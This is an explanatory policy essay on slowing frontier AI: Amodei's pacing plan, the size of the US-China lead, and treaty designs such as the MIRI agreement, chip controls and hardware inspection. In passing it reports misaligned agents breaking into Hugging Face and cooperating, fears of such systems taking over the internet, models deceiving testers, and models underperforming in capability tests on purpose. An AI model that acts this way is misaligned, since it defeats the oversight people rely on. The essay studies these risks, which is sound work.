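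The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The models listed with that estimate go only to December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Although this is a different comparison, many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which suggests that the gap between the two countries may have narrowed.

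Other recent estimates of the American lead vary. Wang put it at six to nine months in November 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China's lag could reach nine months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that this Chinese model matched a closed American one within 93 days, though the best closed models were still well ahead of it. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

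With a four-month lead and no copying, a coalition working at half speed would gain four months, and its rival would catch up after eight months. With a nine-month lead and *d* at a half, the coalition would gain 18 months. These results would justify very different policies, and the evidence doesn't rule out either.

A rival can erase a coalition's lead in AI by stealing its models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state, so a coalition that slowed down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead than one that raced.

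### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan that would in effect test partial restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the rate at which models become more capable, without halting training. His first reason is that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors much faster. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned systems could cooperate. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet.

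The plan has three steps, which could happen in a different order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of its employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
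3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. That step slows a company only a little, and it creates a way to check the more demanding promises that might follow. At the second step, the companies would slow down together, so Amodei was not asking Anthropic to fall behind alone.

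The second step would still leave China out. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can then slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He believes a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, because those projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and might also give China military dominance. This is a second-best approach, in which companies slow down by less than would be ideal if everyone slowed down.

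Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a seven-month lead, the second step can't provide that unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. If *d* is a half, the step would provide just over a year. To gain two years, the companies would need a much larger lead or China's cooperation.

### How others responded

Two people with the power to carry out the plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, responded favourably to it (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to pace AI development (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). At least one signer, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi, *The Pacing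 of the Frontier*).

Leicht saw three obstacles. The companies hadn't agreed on what to limit, such as capabilities or the computing power used for research. Not all of them supported the idea, and he thought the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer didn't take part. The government would also have to want it, and Trump had indicated that he didn't.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can protect a leader from its competitors. That is a good reason to have someone other than the companies set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits would be bad for safety.

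Other critics thought the plan would let China win the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls it "self-sabotage" and praises Trump for declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy's better argument is about open-weight models. Amodei wants every model to have someone in charge who can withdraw it, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights. If American companies stopped releasing such models, developers would build on Chinese ones instead, so the safety rule would move users to other models that nobody can withdraw. People had already downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

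Anthropic had argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei tries to reconcile that position with slowing down by setting a limit on the slowdown.

Beijing dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, but Singer suspects that this reflected the state of relations with Washington and might change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The Toda Peace Institute adds that countries are unlikely to see rules as legitimate if they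 had no part in writing them, which is a problem for any plan in which democracies go first and invite others later.

Bauschard, like Katzke and Futerman, fears that the AI race could start a war, because Chinese leaders might act, perhaps against Taiwan, before an overwhelming American advantage became permanent. A coalition that slowed down would make war less likely, since its advantage would be shrinking, but one that used the time to cut off China's supply of chips and widen its lead might make war more likely.

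By early December, little beyond the first step had happened. The AI Futures Project mentions that METR has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. The second step faces legal as well as political obstacles. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support, and Leicht notes that some say Trump could use competition law to stop them. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might also game a limit on capabilities, for example by making their models deliberately underperform in tests. On the third step, the American and Chinese governments had talked but had not agreed to slow anything down.

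Hardly anyone has restrained themselves under the plan, so it has not yet shown whether partial restraint backfires. The results so far show that companies will offer easy steps before any that would slow them down.

### Alignment methods that rivals can copy

Limits on what developers may build slow them down, but alignment work might not slow them much. Much of the argument about disadvantage assumes that safety means going slower. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant 2 per cent slower progress, a coalition with a seven-month lead would take 29 years to lose it.

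Alignment methods can also make systems outside an agreement safer, which a slowdown does only indirectly. A laboratory can publish a technique, and a rival has its own reasons to use it, since a model that deceives its operators is of little use to a company or a military.

Such methods may also become easier to find. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AIs to be useful for alignment research. A developer could use a method those AIs found without having access to the AIs themselves.

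This seems most likely for failures that developers already know how to measure, because the AIs can then check whether a fix worked. But people worry most about failures that a capable model might hide from its testers, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

Sharing such methods might also speed rivals up. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, partly to make AI do what people want. It improved language models' behaviour and made them far more useful. Companies in the United States and China adopted it to build chatbots, and it intensified the race to build language models.

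The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities in this way. In one proposal, companies would spend 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers, 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, and 5 per cent on making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of computing power on them would, so about a fifth of the safety effort would also speed up AI. Publishing the research would give rivals some of the benefit, but it would also discourage companies from disguising capabilities research as safety work, since their competitors would get the results for free.

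This can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the American system carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster and the Chinese one 50 per cent, and China had a 20 per cent chance of winning. Suppose a published method cut the risk from the Chinese system to 30 per cent but also helped China catch up. The overall risk would be lower than the original 18 per cent as long as China's chance of winning stayed below 40 per cent, twice what it was before.

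A realist would object that this counts only disasters. If China won with a system that worked perfectly, the United States would, by sharing, have helped its rival dominate it. Someone who fears that outcome as much as a disaster has an enmity of 1 in the race model, and should be much more reluctant to share.

Laboratories can reduce the conflict by choosing what to publish. A test that detects when a model is deceiving its evaluators does little to help a rival build a stronger model. A training method that makes agents follow long instructions more reliably could help a rival a lot, and it also makes agents better at carrying out a cyberattack. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals how their models are built and have outside auditors check what they leave out. That would protect some of the lead but might make the safety results harder for other developers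 to use.

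## Agreements built to work without every country

An agreement doesn't need every country if its members can prevent or deter the rest from building dangerous systems. Several groups have designed AI agreements on this principle. They all have to deal with the incentive to stay out, since an outsider benefits from the safety that members' restraint provides without limiting itself, and can use the time to catch up.

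### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied agreements that nobody can force countries to join or stay in. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He found that such an agreement can have many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve by themselves, so membership is small when cooperation would achieve a lot.

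Suppose ten identical countries each decide how much effort to put into safety. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes *x* units reduces its own payoff by *x*²/2. If each country considers only itself, each makes 1 unit and gets 9.5. If all ten do what is best for the group, each makes 10 units and gets 50. But a country that left this coalition would cut its effort to 1 while the other nine made 9 units each, and it would get 81.5. Every member has the same reason to leave, so the coalition shrinks until it has three members. Each of them gets 11.5, the same as it would get by leaving. The ten countries together then achieve about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

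With these costs and benefits, the stable coalition has three members whether there are ten countries or 190. The problem could be worse for AI, because outsiders might use the members' restraint to overtake them, while in this example they only benefit from the members' efforts.

### Penalties and minimum membership

William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no coalition that cut emissions much was stable without penalties, but small tariffs could keep a large coalition stable at a moderate carbon price. Higher carbon prices made it harder to keep members. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly.

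The ten-country example shows why a more ambitious treaty needs a larger penalty to enforce it. If the other nine keep to the treaty whatever happens, a country that abandons an effort of 10 gains 40.5, so the penalty has to be at least that large. If the treaty requires an effort of 5, a penalty of 8 is enough. The less ambitious treaty still achieves 69 per cent of the possible gain, with about a fifth of the penalty.

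Another remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. If the treaty needs all ten, a country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so it can't gain by staying out while the others act. But the other nine would then rather go ahead without it, getting 41.5 each instead of 9.5. A country that foresees this may refuse anyway.

The threat to abandon the agreement is more believable between the United States and China, because neither would slow down for long while the other raced. A clause for AI would therefore work better if it required ratification by specific countries instead of a set number. Draper's peace treaty needs 40 ratifications, and all of them could come from countries without a frontier developer. But naming the necessary members gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't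 enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some still haven't.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed design comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team therefore proposes a coalition that restrains its own members and also acts against outsiders.

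The United States and China would form its Executive Council, which could expand later and would decide by consensus. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week for 10²² operations but two years for 10²⁴, so smaller clusters would be of little use for a forbidden run.

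Control over outsiders depends on the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. Even sales of this equipment between members would need consent from both Washington and Beijing, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

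In a later post about countries that stay out, MIRI concedes that a single reckless project outside the agreement could nullify everyone else's restraint. Researchers might move to an outside country, or a member might secretly send its own forbidden work there. Outsiders could also design better chips or find ways to train models with fewer of them. MIRI answers that most of these problems matter much less if outsiders have few chips. The chips they already own would wear out and become obsolete, and would be hard to replace.

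The coalition would work like a climate club, but with a much heavier penalty for staying out. Members would get access to its computing clusters for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. A country that stayed out would lose its chip supply, and members could ban imports of its AI services to stop its companies from undercutting theirs by ignoring safety rules.

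The draft also includes rules to stop people from taking forbidden research abroad, a form of leakage. Members would have to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from funding, teaching, hosting or otherwise helping with such research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to do it would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for an outside government to hire them.

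If any state, member or not, started a prohibited project, members would begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. They could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips and, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force.

This plan can't work without the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers. It also needs the Netherlands and Taiwan, although neither is a leading developer of AI models, and South Korea, where two of the three main makers of AI memory chips are based. Any other country that already owns a large stock of advanced chips would have to join too. Taiwan is the most awkward case, since Beijing regards it as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without being a party to the Non-Proliferation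 Treaty.

### Certificates and blacklists

Milder designs put pressure on outsiders without trying to take away their chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects. It would check whether each government enforced international standards on the developers within its borders. Under this proposal, other countries could ban imports of any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.

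If a country without a certificate exports cars designed with a locally developed AI system, certified countries could refuse the cars as well as the AI system. The carmakers would then have a reason to press their government to regulate AI developers, even if the developers exported nothing. Customs officers couldn't easily tell which cars an AI system had helped to design, but as companies come to use AI for nearly everything, officers could treat most goods from an uncertified country as suspect. That would make the penalty easier to apply and much more expensive for everyone.

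Shlomit Wagman, who proposed the "agreement on catastrophe", would instead copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group she once chaired. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also cites the task force as a model for AI. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering. Its standards aren't a treaty. Experts assess each country's laws and how well they work, and the task force publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and the "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

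The lists put pressure on countries that never joined the task force, because banks everywhere read them. A bank may demand more paperwork for payments to a listed country, or stop handling them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make the financing of terrorism a crime.

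Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. Panels of experts from governments and companies would judge whether countries and developers met agreed criteria. The criteria would measure results, since rules about technical methods would go out of date within months. Countries and developers that met the criteria would gain market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. An AI blacklist might, for example, lead cloud companies to check customers in a listed country more closely, or insurers to charge them more.

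Certification shuts out a country that nobody has assessed until it proves that its rules are adequate, which would be hard on a poor country without an AI regulator. Under Wagman's blacklist, the same country could trade normally until assessors found a problem. Certification therefore leaves fewer gaps, but a blacklist is easier to start because a few large economies can publish one without first inspecting every country.

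Neither design would do much about a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad. North Korea has been on the blacklist for years and still launders money. Lists are also weak against powerful countries. In 2016 the task force rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but didn't put it on either list. Trade pressure might bring most countries up to a common standard of testing and security, which would be valuable against harms that accumulate. It would help less if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, because it would barely affect the most dangerous developers.

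### How inspection makes cheating less attractive

A coalition's own members must also find it worthwhile to stay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models this choice for two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that whoever cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of cheating is then *U*(1 − *r*)*w*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

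Aarne and Petrie suggest that *U* might be 1.5 and *r* 10 per cent. Cheating then pays only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. The table gives this threshold for other values:

| Value of winning (*U*) | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Inspection works by lowering *w*. If the other side discovers the cheating at once and starts racing too, two evenly matched rivals each have about a 50 per cent chance of winning. Better inspection can't bring *w* below that, so where the threshold is under 50 per cent, even perfect inspection wouldn't make the agreement stable. On the other hand, if *U* is 1.5 and *r* is above a third, cheating doesn't pay even for a certain winner. (Aarne and Petrie's general formula puts this point at two-thirds, which looks like a slip in the algebra.)

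Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is too optimistic in one respect. Most governments would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, so the model should give losing a higher value than catastrophe. If that value were 0.5, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent.

A country that is ahead also has less reason to join. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and winning was worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, it would prefer the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. China could make up the difference with concessions, for instance on trade.

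Aarne and Petrie want to build inspection into AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, that could prove what the chip had been used for without revealing everything on it. Rivals would have to trust the device, so each side might supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also sample devices at random from the factories. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

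*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the related point that a treaty's inspectors need quite different mechanisms from a domestic regulator. A regulator can order a company to open its records, while a treaty's inspectors may be dealing with a government that wants to deceive them. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could resist such a government to take two to five years to develop, so their agreement would begin with human inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use.

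The same kind of chip could also block forbidden training, but Aarne and Petrie think this would probably make an agreement less stable. If one country secretly found a way around the restriction, it could build up a large lead while its rival's chips were still locked. If the chips only report what they do, both sides can start racing as soon as one of them cheats, so each has less to gain from cheating and less to fear from being cheated.

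Chips that only report forbidden computing would be too weak, however, if a few hours of it could give a country a decisive advantage, because its rival wouldn't have time to respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find such a quick advantage plausible.

### How long a country should have to wait before leaving

A country that leaves openly can also endanger the others, so most treaties require it to give notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members gave notice when building began, they would be free to resume their own work by the time the outsider was ready.

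Four months is a fairly short notice period. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about 28 per cent had shorter ones. It may still be too long, because members would have to discover the construction before giving notice. If that took a month, they would remain bound for a month after the outsider had caught up.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, because they worry that it could take its chips and knowledge with it and start a race. During those 12 months, the country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face sanctions or force afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the threat of punishment.

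These proposals differ because they make different assumptions about outsiders. Finke assumes that members can't reliably prevent a non-member from getting chips or predict when it will, so they need to be able to withdraw quickly. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would recommend having no withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to control the chip supply, which would make departing members a greater danger than outsiders.

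Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years unless its members agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by another two years. A fixed end date makes it easier for a sceptical government to sign. But developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race.

### If Washington and Beijing won't join together

The MIRI agreement needs the United States and China, the two governments least likely to trust each other. Wagman also calls an understanding between them essential, though she thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could make it last. Each has been gathering its own partners. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in China and without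 the United States. Two rival certifying bodies would probably each approve their own side's developers and reject the other's.

Defenders of these designs can reply that an agreement between two governments is still far easier to reach than one among 193. The two governments do sign the same documents when little is at stake. Less than seven weeks after the Shanghai ceremony, ministers from the G20 countries, including China, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies that favoured innovation. The statement is weak evidence that the two would accept inspectors in their data centres. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose starting with small steps that build confidence.

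A coalition without China could still restrict China's access to chips, as the United States and its allies already do. But China is developing its own supply chain, and exclusion would give it a stronger reason to hurry. Such a coalition might slow China down without making American or Chinese developers more careful.

### Cheaper training and open-weight models

Controlling chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to keep the same safety margin. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

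This is why their draft bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. They think the research ban is enforceable because relatively few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds.

That argument has weakened. It assumed that AI systems couldn't do much of this research themselves, which was reasonable in August 2025. A year later, Amodei argued for a slowdown partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were working on, even on chips not being used for training. Scher and colleagues warned that this monitoring would be more invasive, and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

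Open-weight models cause a similar problem, since no export control can recall a file that people have already downloaded. The draft would let people go on using these models and limit only how much further anyone may train them. Running millions of copies takes many chips, so chip controls would restrict the scale of misuse, but they wouldn't stop one person from asking one copy for help with a pathogen.

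### Evasion inside a member country

Beijing could sign in good faith and still fail to control every Chinese company or local government, as happened with the illegal CFC-11 factories. Local officials may protect a data centre that brings jobs and tax revenue. American companies would be tempted to cheat too.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would rely on sales records, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families to find these. A member could also request a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours.

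But the Executive Council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could veto one of an American site. A veto would look suspicious, and each government could still use its own intelligence agencies, but the veto power is a serious gap in an agreement meant for rivals that don't trust each other.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a related trick, in which a government lets some of its chips "go missing" and denies knowing where they are. Their solution is a chip that stops working unless an authority regularly renews its licence. The missing chips would soon be useless, whether a smuggler or the government had taken them. This wouldn't help with existing chips unless engineers could modify them.

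### The danger of using force

An agreement that authorises attacks on data centres could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Attacking a data centre in Russia, or in China if it had left the agreement, would be far more dangerous because both countries, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

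Members might also attack on bad evidence, or use the agreement as an excuse to attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. The draft forbids using force to take territory or overthrow a government, and an attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

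Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against programmes they fear, whatever treaties say, and that clear rules make both miscalculation and abuse less likely. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports this reply, since an unrestricted race could also lead to attacks on data centres. Whether the threat is justified depends on how dangerous the project is. If a strike had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, it would make sense only if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone will therefore accept a risk of war that someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent should reject.

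### Whether this concedes the realist's point

A realist could say that these designs replace international cooperation with domination by the strong. Two great powers would decide which computers everyone else may own, and punish those who disobeyed. This would fit Mearsheimer's view that agreements reflect the distribution of power.

Supporters can accept most of that description. Realists argue that no authority above states exists to enforce an agreement, but under these designs powerful states can enforce one themselves if it serves their interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave a few countries privileges that it denied to the rest. If the strongest states can keep weaker ones from building dangerous systems, an agreement can work without universal consent.

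The objection still applies to the great powers themselves, because no one could enforce the agreement against both of them. If Washington and Beijing agreed to relax the limits, or each chose to race, the other members could do very little. They couldn't even amend the text, since the MIRI draft only lets them make recommendations to the Executive Council. India or Brazil might reasonably refuse to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues leave room for more countries on the council, but every new member would have a veto, so the council would respond more slowly when the technology changed.
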